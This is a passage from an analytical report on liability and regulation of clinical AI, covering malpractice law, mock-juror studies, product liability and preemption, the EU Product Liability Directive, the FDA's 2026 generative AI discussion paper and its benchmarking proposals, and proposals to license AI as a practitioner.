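| 9 mm | More tests (right) | Overrides it | No | Yes |
| 9 mm | No follow-up (wrong) | Follows it | No | Yes |
| 4 mm | No follow-up (wrong) | Follows it | Yes | No |
| 4 mm | More tests (right) | Overrides it | Yes | No |

The doctor's liability depends on whether the care was standard, not on whether the AI was right. In the last row, the program found a cancer and the doctor ignored the finding, but the doctor would probably still win the case. Few competent radiologists would investigate a 4 mm nodule in someone who has never smoked, and nobody could have known at the time that the program's suggestion was correct.

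The safest way for a doctor to use AI is therefore "as a confirmatory tool to support existing decision-making processes", according to a passage quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. That is a poor use of a program that outperforms doctors. It can still catch their lapses, but a cautious doctor will ignore it whenever it recommends something better than the guidelines do.

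Price and colleagues thought AI might eventually become part of the standard of care, MedTech Dive reported. According to HealthExec, they also predicted that doctors would be able to defend an unusual decision by pointing to the AI's advice well before courts held anyone liable for rejecting it.

### What jurors think

Jurors may reason differently from legal scholars. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2020) gave each of 2,000 adults in a nationally representative US sample one of four versions of a case. An AI recommended either standard or nonstandard treatment, the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version.

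When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice lowered their risk of liability. When it recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no similar protection. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes the researchers' "follow both" model, which explains the results by proposing that jurors care both whether the treatment was standard and whether the doctor followed the AI's recommendation.

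The radiologist in the last row of the table, who gave standard care but ignored a correct warning, is therefore less safe from liability than the legal analysis implies. A judge might still end the case before it reached a jury if no expert would testify that the radiologist departed from normal practice.

A 2025 experiment published in NEJM AI tested that kind of disagreement. More than 1,300 participants considered two lawsuits against a radiologist, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed lung cancer. Some learned that an AI had found the abnormality, and others that the AI had missed it too (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025).

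For the brain bleed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had caught what the radiologist missed, compared with half when both had missed it. For the lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had caught it (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). The AI could have helped both radiologist and patient, but its correct finding made the radiologist's defence much harder.

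Information about the AI's errors softened these judgements. Only about a third of participants sided with the patient after learning that the AI had also missed the bleed and how often its all-clears are wrong (Medicine@Brown, 2025). Xi and Shroff (2025) report 34.0% for the bleed and 56.4% for the cancer in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*.

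False alarms matter just as much to a radiologist who overrode a correct warning. If a program flags ten nodules for every cancer, a good radiologist has to dismiss nine of them, but a jury sees only the one that was cancer. Without the program's error rate, jurors can't tell a careless override from a reasonable one that turned out badly.

Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a March 2026 study in which 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who read a scan either once or twice. Bettelheim reports that double-checking could also reduce the risk of liability, if doctors can find the time.

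The percentages are a poor guide to real verdicts because participants read a short invented case, while a jury might listen to rival experts for a week. The direction of the effect is more believable, and it could change doctors' behaviour well before any trial. Michael Bernstein, who led the NEJM AI study, worries that radiologists will order a scan for every flag just to protect themselves. A doctor who does that is no longer exercising the independent judgement that the exemption for decision support depends on.

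### Suing the maker

When the AI was right and the radiologist overrode it, the patient has a weak claim against the maker, unless the program raised so many false alarms that doctors had learned to ignore it. If the program instead rated a cancer as harmless, her claim is stronger. To sue over a product defect, she must first establish that software is a product.

The best-known recent ruling on whether software is a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that software is not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let much of the case proceed. It treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or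 expressions within the app" (quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). This was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

The distinction comes from older cases about books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on a mushroom encyclopedia and ate poisonous mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product. But it accepted that aeronautical charts could be products, because a pilot uses them like a compass, and suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be one too. A program that marks nodules on a scan looks like a chart, while a chatbot that explains a scan report looks more like the encyclopedia. Even so, the *Garcia* ruling gives patients a way to challenge the chatbot's design.

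She would then have to prove the defect. Glenn Cohen, who co-wrote the 2019 analysis, told Medical Brief that patients may struggle even to learn how an AI works, let alone show that it caused the bad outcome.

A claim that the maker failed to warn the patient faces a different obstacle, the learned intermediary rule. The maker of a prescription drug or device usually has to warn only the doctor, who is supposed to advise the patient. If the label told radiologists how often the program misses small cancers, the patient generally can't sue the maker for not telling her. The rule depends on a doctor reading the warning and being able to act on it, so it would make little sense for the later phases of Doctronic's pilot, in which no doctor sees the case before the patient gets the drug, or for ChatGPT users, who have no intermediary.

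When no doctor is involved, a company may blame the patient. In *Don't Blame AI for Your Own Medical Problems*, Gillespie argues that Scott Winters, the former pastor suing OpenAI, failed to take responsibility for his own health. Most states let a jury reduce damages by the plaintiff's share of the fault, so defendants will probably make some version of that argument in court.

Few court rulings show how liability works for clinical AI. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, cites an Alabama wrongful death case, decided in 2023, over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors, which shows why makers like to describe their products as advice.

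In most cases about newer AI, the parties are still exchanging documents. Two patients had strokes after sinus operations in which surgeons used TruDi, a navigation system to which Acclarent had added AI features. One patient alleges that TruDi showed the surgeon's instruments in the wrong place. On 21 September 2026 a Texas appeals court rejected Acclarent's petition over redacted parts of documents in the litigation, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). The court did not decide whether the AI caused an injury, and Acclarent's owner denies that any evidence links the two.

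### How FDA approval can block a claim

Even a patient with good evidence of a defect may lose because of preemption. A 1976 federal law bars states from adding to or departing from the federal safety requirements for a medical device. The Supreme Court treats a successful injury claim as a state requirement, so the outcome depends heavily on what the FDA required of the device.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a woman sued after her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. The part she blamed had reached the market through 510(k) clearance. The Supreme Court let her sue because the FDA had found the part equivalent to an older one and had not required any particular design. The justices noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review and 1,200 hours on a premarket approval.

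*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery. This time the Court blocked the claims, because the catheter had premarket approval. The FDA had reviewed that specific device for safety and effectiveness, and the company could not change its design in ways that affected safety without the FDA's permission. A patient can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's own requirements and state law imposes the same duty, but a breach is hard to discover before a court orders the company to hand over its files.

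Nearly all AI devices reached the market through 510(k), so most of their makers lack this protection. It is less clear whether makers of De Novo devices have it. The special controls for a De Novo device apply only to its type, so its maker could argue that they are specific enough to displace state claims. Makers of decision support software that falls outside the definition of a device have no protection under this law, which covers only devices.

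The arrangement gives companies some reason to seek the strictest review, but it leaves patients with the weakest remedies against the makers of the riskiest devices. If the FDA gave premarket approval to an AI that diagnosed most diseases, the approval would protect the company from most claims about design and warnings, including claims about errors that trials were too small to reveal. It is unclear how far this protection would cover an update made under a predetermined change control plan, since the FDA would have authorised the type of change without seeing the finished version.

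### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, by contrast, regulatory approval is relevant evidence but does not rule out a defect, as Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still governs older products.

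If the lung program went on sale in France in 2027 and missed the nodule, the patient's claim would run roughly as follows:

1. Software is a product even if the hospital uses it over the internet, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product* (2026). The patient has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness.
2. Once she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results. The judge can protect trade secrets.
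3. If the company disobeys, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the company broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned. The AI Act's duties on data and accuracy could become such rules once they apply to medical devices.
4. If technical complexity makes her case excessively difficult to prove, the court may presume a defect or causation, subject to further conditions. The directive gives innovative medical devices as an example. The company can try to rebut any presumption.

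The company also remains responsible after the sale. It can't defend itself by showing that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was an update under its control or its failure to supply a safety update. This may be the most useful rule for software that is updated often. The supplier of a defective component can also be liable, and that might include the developer of a foundation model inside the product.

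The hard part will be deciding what counts as a defect. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) describes the main test as the safety that a person is entitled to expect, and the court may consider the product's ability to keep learning. But a program with 95% sensitivity will miss one cancer in 20 even when it works as labelled. The directive sets no acceptable error rate, so a court could call every miss a defect, or none of them. A company can also generally escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence is attractive to the maker of a neural network that nobody fully understands.

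The time limits suit cancer cases fairly well. The patient has three years to sue from when she learns she has a claim, and the usual ten-year cut-off extends to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

The directive doesn't help a patient whose radiologist overrode a correct program, because she has to prove the doctor's fault under national law. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made some fault-based claims easier by setting common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for harm caused by AI (EU Monitor, *Considerations on COM(2022)495*). The European Commission withdrew it in 2025. By October 2026, members of the European Parliament were arguing over whether to revive such rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

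In September 2026, Italy issued a decree that gives people harmed by AI access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the liability insurer, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. Other countries are late in implementing the surviving EU directive, which covers product liability. Ireland had published no draft law by 4 December, and Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes Spain as being at an early stage. In Britain, where the NHS uses DERM, the Law Commission has proposed treating software as a product, but its final report is not due until late 2027.

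### When a human check stops being worth the cost

The doctor's judgement has been worth having so far, but better AI could change that, and with it the doctor's legal duty. In an ordinary negligence case, a court may weigh the burden of a precaution against the probability of the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the severity of that harm. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947.

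Suppose a radiologist's check of an AI's reading costs $40 and a missed cancer does $500,000 of harm. If the check cuts the chance of a miss by 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000, it is worth $250, and a hospital that skips it looks careless. If a better program leaves the radiologist less to catch, so that the check cuts the chance by only 0.005 points, it is worth $25, which is less than it costs. The check breaks even at 0.008 points.

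Having a radiologist check 100,000 scans costs $4 million with either program. The checks prevent 50 missed cancers with the older program but only five with the newer one, even though the radiologist is no less skilled. They are worth even less if radiologists also overrule some correct findings.

The same reasoning can create a duty to use AI. If a $10 program prevented as much harm as the $40 check once did, a hospital that refused to buy it would be allowing $250 of harm to save $10.

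These averages can mislead, because a $40 check that is wasteful for most patients may be well worth the money for those who differ from the people in the training data. NICE recognised this when it required human review of DERM's results for patients with black or brown skin.

Courts seldom decide malpractice cases by this arithmetic, however, because they look mainly to professional custom. As long as most radiologists read every scan, a hospital that stopped doing so would risk liability even if the reading had become pointless. The famous exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which a patient lost much of her sight to glaucoma. Eye doctors did not routinely test people under 40 for it, but Washington's highest court found her doctors negligent because the test was cheap, harmless and effective. Few courts followed that ruling, but more recently some have moved from asking what doctors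 usually do to asking what a reasonable doctor would do, which gives them more freedom to find that a whole profession has fallen behind.

*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) argues that existing malpractice law will eventually require doctors to use machine diagnosis. Once a system is demonstrably better than doctors, a doctor who diagnoses without it gives inferior care. At first, a doctor and a machine together may do better than either alone, since they make different mistakes. As the machine improves, the doctor adds less and overriding the machine becomes riskier. Lawyers, insurers and hospital managers all have reasons to prefer that doctors defer to it.

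Froomkin and colleagues worry that doctors who no longer diagnose will lose the skill, and that hospitals will stop training replacements. The records used to build later systems would then consist increasingly of diagnoses made by machines, with few people left who could tell when those were wrong. Care could get worse overall even if each hospital's decision to defer to the machine might be sensible. They would therefore change the standard of care to keep doctors meaningfully involved in diagnosis.

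The loss of skill seems the more serious danger. Bad data is less of a problem when a biopsy or the later course of a disease shows whether the diagnosis was right, but it is a real problem when nobody checks, as with the lesions that DERM clears. Requiring a doctor to review every case would be an expensive solution, wasting $15 a scan in the example above. Having radiologists read a random tenth of scans without seeing the AI's answer would keep them in practice and produce independent data for much less money.

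California has moved in the direction Froomkin and colleagues favour. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* reports that the state passed a law in 2026 requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI. Doctors may still feel less free to use that judgement if jurors punish them for disagreeing with the AI.

### Contracts and insurance

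Hospitals and AI companies are arguing over liability for clinical AI before courts have settled it. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. He describes a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI developers over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. Anderson said that in most states the health care provider is currently liable.

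A contract can shift the cost through indemnification, a promise by one party to cover the other's losses. IDx-DR's maker agreed to cover losses from its software's errors, but a vendor with strong bargaining power can require the buyer to indemnify it. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* says that it is now a buyer's market and suggests that hospitals bargain for indemnification, adequate developer insurance and the removal of disclaimers. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* describes contracts that set higher liability limits for clinical tools than for administrative ones. Some require the parties to renegotiate after a major update, which is sensible because the update may change the program's error rate.

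An insurer that covers thousands of doctors can predict its yearly losses because doctors mostly make mistakes independently. AI is harder to insure in this respect because a faulty update can reach every hospital on the same night. If the update caused 2,000 injuries at $500,000 each, the claims would total $1 billion, and a start-up with a $10 million policy could pay 1% of them. A legal requirement to carry insurance therefore protects patients only if the minimum coverage grows with the number of patients treated using the software.

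### Shields, caps and strict liability

On 9 November 2026, the House of Delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA) voted to seek laws protecting doctors who choose not to use an AI tool or who decline its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The AMA also wants to protect doctors when a product they used as intended injures a patient. It wants makers to be liable for defective products and required to carry insurance. A hospital or insurer that required doctors to use a particular product could also be responsible. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA is also targeting vendors' indemnification clauses.

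State medical boards have instead tended to hold physicians responsible. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the American Medical Association complained to Law360 that principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards would make the physician solely liable.

The AMA has a good argument about compulsory tools. A doctor who must use a program, and can't see that it relied on an outdated diagnosis, can't prevent the harm. The maker and the hospital can test the program, monitor it and spread the cost of injuries over many patients. But a rule that protected doctors both when they follow an AI and when they reject it could excuse almost any decision, including the careless override in the 9 mm nodule case. It would be better to protect only doctors who record a reason that a competent colleague could accept.

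Shielding doctors from liability could also leave patients with nobody to sue. If the product had premarket approval, federal preemption might block the claim against its maker too, and a state can't undo that. Any state that adopts the AMA's plan should protect the doctor only if the patient has a real claim against someone else.

The Cicero Institute, a think tank, has included a cap on damages in its model bill for licensing AI. A cap makes insurance cheaper and more predictable, which may bring useful products to market sooner. But it also leaves the most severely injured patients to bear any losses above the cap, and weakens the maker's incentive to prevent rare disasters.

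Strict liability, by contrast, would make the company pay even if it was careful. Patients would not have to investigate how a neural network went wrong, and the price of the software would reflect the injuries it causes. But if strict liability applied only to AI, it could discourage hospitals from using AI even when it is safer. Suppose radiologists miss 100 cancers in a large group of patients, 30 of them through negligence. At $500,000 for each negligent miss, they or their insurers owe $15 million. If an AI missed only 50 but its maker had to pay for every one, the maker would owe $25 million, and hospitals might keep the radiologists for that reason alone.

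That distortion would disappear if the AI's maker had to pay only for errors that a competent doctor would have avoided. But as AI surpasses doctors, fewer of its errors would meet that test, and most of the patients it injured would get nothing. A no-fault fund, like the one that compensates Americans for some vaccine injuries, could pay them without a trial. To keep companies motivated to make their products safe, the fund would have to charge each one according to how often its product causes harm, which requires outcome data that few makers of clinical AI now collect.

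## The FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices

Courts deal with clinical AI after it has injured someone, but the FDA has to decide beforehand what a company must prove. It is still working that out for generative AI. On 18 August 2026, it published a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither guidance nor policy, and the FDA states that it is not proposing to change how it regulates these devices or telling companies what evidence to submit. The FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes.

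Specialists disagree about that authority. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the FDA's ideas for testing before sale fit its existing processes, but its ideas for monitoring after sale may need new powers. A commentary published on Mondaq, *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past*, goes further, saying Congress would almost certainly have to change the statute. Lenz's narrower view is more convincing. The FDA's special controls for sepsis tools already require companies to test them clinically and monitor them after sale. Imposing such duties on a product like UpDoc would be harder, because the agency cleared it under an old regulation with no detailed controls.

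The FDA starts from the premise that its usual way of testing software may not work for generative devices. Reviewers have relied on tests across a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but a generative device may have too many of both for this approach to work. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, quotes this explanation from the agency in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

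### Two axes of risk

The FDA would judge the risk of each function in two ways. One axis is what the function does, in four steps:

1. It gives non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of heart disease.
2. It gives information that directs the user towards an action, such as going to hospital now.
3. It takes action under a clinician's supervision.
4. It acts with full autonomy.

The other axis is how much harm could follow if somebody relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the agency's examples, which fit into a small grid:

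| | Less harm if wrong | More harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Gives advice** | Using hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain; how to adjust long-acting insulin |
| **Acts autonomously** | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke |

An unnecessary antibiotic can cause side effects, but a clot-dissolving drug can kill a patient whose stroke was caused by bleeding. Insulin advice is in the high-harm column, although the FDA cleared UpDoc without a clinical study.

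Companies could not make advice less directive by adding "talk to your doctor". The FDA would assess whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can end with an instruction. It might also rate a function as riskier when patients use it, since they may not recognise a wrong answer. It would count both too much and too little caution as errors, so a program that sent everyone to the emergency department would score badly.

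The point about disclaimers applies only to products that are already devices, so it may not affect OpenAI. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA doesn't explain which generative functions are devices. The FDA also doesn't explain how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III, or how much evidence each part of the grid would require. A company can therefore work out roughly where its product belongs on the grid, but not what it would have to submit.

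### Testing a device the way examiners test a doctor

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to evaluating generative AI devices, drawing partly on academic proposals to license AI. The approach resembles how medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors, by testing a sample of their knowledge and skills and then watching them at work. A company would first run large numbers of tests without patients, which the agency calls benchmarking, and then confirm the results in conditions closer to real care. In both stages it would test the finished product, not the foundation model inside it.

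The FDA lists ten elements for benchmarking, and a company would use those that suit its product's purpose and risk:

- **Safety (three elements).** The device should recognise an emergency and escalate in time. It should stay within its purpose when users try to manipulate it, without refusing legitimate requests. It should also admit uncertainty and defer to a clinician when necessary, because false confidence counts as a safety failure.
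- **Clinical proficiency (four elements).** These cover medical knowledge, gathering and analysing information, calculations such as doses adjusted for kidney function, and clear communication.
- **Generalisability (two elements).** The device should give consistent answers when users rephrase a question or talk for a long time. It should also work for people with different backgrounds, accents and levels of literacy.
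- **Agentic conduct (one element).** A device that carries out tasks by itself should plan within safe limits, notice when a tool fails and get human approval before doing anything irreversible.

The app described earlier, which tells people with asthma whether to go to hospital, would rank high on the grid even though it only gives advice, because that advice directs action and a wrong answer could be fatal. The numbers that follow are invented.

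The company writes 3,000 test conversations, 600 of them about emergencies, and decides in advance that the app may miss at most 2% of the emergencies. Some conversations begin with a mild cough and get worse, to test how quickly the app reacts. In others, a user asks about a child's rash, which is outside the app's purpose, or enters 4,500 instead of 450 for a breathing test. The company also repeats the same attack in different words and dialects. It can skip the agentic element unless the app can take actions such as calling an ambulance.

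The app misses 9 of the 600 emergencies, or 1.5%, but with a sample of this size the true rate could be as high as about 2.8%. The app therefore passes only if the FDA applies the 2% limit to the observed rate rather than to the upper end of the confidence interval. Bayesian Health set the stricter kind of target, based on the confidence interval, for its sepsis tool. The tool missed that target for sensitivity, and the FDA still cleared it.

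Testing a sample of skills is the only practical way to evaluate a product that accepts any question, but the product may perform differently on untested cases. ChatGPT Health handled strokes and meningitis well and severe asthma attacks badly, so a benchmark without asthma cases would have made it look much safer than it was. Rephrasing the questions tests whether the answers are stable, but it can't reveal failures in a type of emergency that nobody thought to include.

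Innolitics reports that the FDA is also open to shared benchmarks, which would let reviewers compare products on the same test. The agency recognises that a model may have seen a public test's questions during training, or that every model may score so well that the test no longer distinguishes them. Somebody would have to keep the questions secret and replace them regularly, as with licensing exams for doctors, and the FDA would have to find the money for it.

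### From old records to a trial

Clinical confirmation could take five forms. Innolitics lists them in order of rigour and of how much they expose patients to the device. The asthma company could use them as follows:

1. **Retrospective evaluation.** It runs the app on old messages to a nurse advice line and checks the advice against what happened to each patient. These patients were answering a nurse's questions, though, and the app might have asked different ones.
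2. **Shadow deployment.** The app processes new messages to the advice line, but the nurses and patients never see its answers.
3. **Standardised patient interactions.** Trained actors play people with asthma and mention some symptoms only if the app asks.
4. **Clinician adjudication.** Doctors grade the app's advice in real cases, perhaps without knowing whether it came from the app or a nurse.
5. **Prospective study.** Patients use the app and the company follows what happens to them. It might assign some patients at random to usual care for comparison.

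The FDA doesn't think every device needs a prospective study. The asthma app probably needs one, because even if its advice is perfect in a shadow deployment, a frightened person at home could misread or ignore it.

Such a study would have to be large. To show with 95% confidence that the app misses fewer than 2% of emergencies, the company would need about 150 emergencies without a single miss. If one user in 100 has an emergency, that would take about 15,000 users, or about 24,000 if the app missed one emergency. The FDA concedes that some of these designs may lack the statistical power of a traditional trial, and it asks how companies should set sample sizes.

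### What counts as good enough

Many medical questions have no single correct answer. For these, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or with "a median clinician in practice". The choice could decide whether a product passes. Suppose a panel agrees that 200 patients need emergency care. The median doctor, working alone, sends 176 of them and the asthma app sends 180. The app does better than the median doctor, but would fail a standard of 95% agreement with the panel.

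The median is the more realistic comparison, because patients normally see one doctor rather than a panel. But it is a low standard for a product that may repeat the same mistake with thousands of people. Digital Health Insights also finds it unclear how an "average clinician" standard would fit with legal liability. In a negligence case, a court considers what should have happened to one patient, so a good average would not excuse missing an attack that any competent doctor would have recognised. Both comparisons also become less useful once a system is better than the clinicians who judge it.

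The FDA would accept another language model as a grader of these answers if it were independent of both the device company and the developer of the model being tested. Innolitics, which sells this kind of testing, suggests that doctors grade 1,000 reports and a language model then grade the other 9,000, which would make large tests affordable. But two models from unrelated companies may have learned the same mistake from similar training data, and the grader would then mark a wrong answer as correct. Innolitics accepts that doctors should check a sample of the model's grades. That sample should include answers the model passed, because any shared mistakes would be among them.

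Lenz raises a more basic objection, that the FDA doesn't discuss how to write requirements for a device whose outputs vary. A maker should derive its pass marks from these requirements, called design inputs, which state what a product must do. They are easy to write for a dose calculator, whose correct output follows from a formula. But an engineer can't test whether the asthma app "recognises a dangerous attack" until someone decides which symptoms count, how many questions the app may ask before it acts and how many false alarms are tolerable. Lenz says the FDA should arguably have addressed this question before discussing risk and testing. The example above supports the point, because the company couldn't use the FDA's ideas to decide whether a 2% miss rate is acceptable.

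### Less proof before sale, more monitoring after it

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. A company might repeat its benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift in performance. The FDA asks whether AI "supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring.

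Innolitics has argued for this trade since 2024. It points out that a premarket study covers one version of a product in one group of patients, months before launch, and can cost enough to bankrupt a small company before it sells anything. Monitoring covers the current version with the people who use it. In an earlier consultation, the American Hospital Association argued that detailed monitoring plans could streamline clearance, according to 24x7.

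The weakness is that patients bear the extra uncertainty until the monitoring finds a problem. Suppose the asthma app has 100,000 conversations a month, 1,000 of them about emergencies. It missed 1.5% of emergencies in the benchmark, but with real users, who describe their symptoms badly, it misses 5%. That is 35 more a month than the company expected. Repeating the benchmark won't reveal them, because the app still does well on it. Drift monitoring may not help either, because nothing has changed since launch. If clinicians review a random 500 conversations a month, they will see about five emergencies, and on average one miss every four months. By then the app will have missed about 140 more emergencies than expected. The company could find the problem much sooner by checking which users later went to hospital, but it would need access to hospital records.

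The trade therefore makes sense for advice about poison ivy, where errors do little harm, but makes much less sense for advice about chest pain. The trade would be easier to defend for high-risk products if the FDA limited the number of users until the company had collected outcomes for enough of them.

The FDA may also be less flexible in practice than in its discussion papers. Lenz notes that the agency's guidance on weighing benefits and risks already allows it to authorise some devices while questions about effectiveness remain, and to answer those questions with data collected later. In Lenz's experience, the device centre has been reluctant to do so.

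### When the supplier changes the model

Many generative devices run on a model that belongs to another company. The asthma company might test its app thoroughly in March, and the supplier might change the model in April. The app would then be a different product, although the asthma company had changed nothing and might not know that the model had changed.

The FDA asks how device companies should detect and respond to such changes, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. A contract could require the supplier to give notice. The company could also pay to keep a fixed version of the model, at least until the supplier retired it. Innolitics proposed in 2024 that companies repeat a performance test every night. If the asthma app missed 9 of 600 emergencies on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, its maker could switch it off the next morning. But a rise from 9 to 12 might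 be chance, because a generative model's answers vary from one run to the next.

Once the company knows about the change, it could rerun the original benchmarks and compare the results. The FDA suggests that a predetermined change control plan could cover this. That would fill a gap in UpDoc's plan, which doesn't expressly cover replacing the language model.

The FDA suggests a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File, in which a model's developer would give the agency confidential details about the model, including its architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures in health care and any commitment to announce updates. A device company could then cite the file in its own application, with the developer's permission. Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device company would still have to prove its product safe and effective (Applied Clinical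 Trials, 2026).

The file would help FDA reviewers more than it would help the device company, which might have to cite information it isn't allowed to read. It is also unclear why a large AI developer would take part. The FDA refers to a "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the file useful. Innolitics thinks developers could use it to attract medical customers. That may persuade a smaller developer, but a company with hundreds of millions of users has little need for a few device makers as customers. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of general-purpose models to give information to companies that build on them.

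### What the commenters wanted

The FDA accepted comments until 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 and describes the advice as widely varied. Patients, health care providers and device companies all took part, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the two axes to guide risk management and evidence planning, but opposes using them to decide a device's class or its route to market. It also asks for objective criteria with worked examples, because otherwise two companies could describe similar products differently. The Chamber warns that if requirements rise sharply at a boundary, companies will design their products to stay just below it. That warning is credible, since intended use and Europe's Rule 11 already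 give companies similar incentives.

The Chamber also objects to treating functions as riskier just because patients use them, and to broad claims of "competency". It would rather test specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care. The two sides are closer on testing than the Chamber's letter suggests, because most of the FDA's ten elements are tasks of this kind. But the Chamber is right that passing these tests shouldn't allow a manufacturer to advertise its device as competent in medicine generally.

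*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of their devices. The groups argue that these companies are best equipped to evaluate the tools. That is true of testing before sale, and the FDA could require more of it. But the FDA can't change state malpractice law, so doctors would still need courts or legislatures to protect them from lawsuits.

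**The American Medical Association wants oversight in proportion to risk.** It says this should protect patients while supporting responsible innovation. The AMA had published a framework for agentic AI on 13 October, six days before the deadline. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, quotes the framework's central principle, that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence" and maintained through performance. The framework would assign responsibility according to how much each party controls the system, knows about its risks and can prevent harm. Under that test, a developer would often carry more responsibility than a doctor, but a hospital that ignored warnings about a product would also be responsible.

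Device companies and radiologists had disagreed in an earlier consultation about whether the FDA needs a new approach. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that AdvaMed, which lobbies for device makers, thought the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market.

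### Individual decisions may come before guidance

Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health centre, told STAT that the goal is "formal policy guidance", with a general document and narrower ones on difficult topics (Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). Reuter reported that the agency was still planning that policy in early November, and Covington warns that it could take months or years. The main guidance documents took years to appear after the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices. The agency was authorising change control plans by 2020, well before Congress gave it express authority to do so.

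Something similar may now happen in radiology. In March 2026 the FDA granted Breakthrough Device designation to Cognita Chest X-Ray, and in June Aidoc announced the same designation for its First Read product. Both use generative AI to draft a preliminary report on a chest X-ray for a radiologist to review, whereas most earlier tools only checked for particular findings. The designation makes it easier for a company to work with the FDA during development and review, but it doesn't allow the company to sell the product. If the FDA authorises either product, the evidence it accepts could become the practical standard for competitors before any guidance exists.

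Congress may also act. In late October Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate health committee, released a draft of the PATIENT AI Act and invited comments until 1 December. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* reports that it would let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis and specify which AI health products the agency oversees. Rolling evaluation could help with models that change every few months. Specifying the products could answer whether a generative health product is a device at all, a question the FDA left out of its discussion paper.

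## Proposals to license AI as a practitioner

The FDA may borrow its tests from medical education, but it would still treat AI as a product. Three proposals, none of which is law, would go further and license AI to practise, as states license doctors and nurses.

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) bases its licensing proposal on nurse practitioners and physician assistants, because these clinicians work under varying degrees of supervision. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published a second proposal in JAMA in April 2026, and Bergman explained it in an interview with Penn LDI. The third is the Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures.

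| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | Cicero Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
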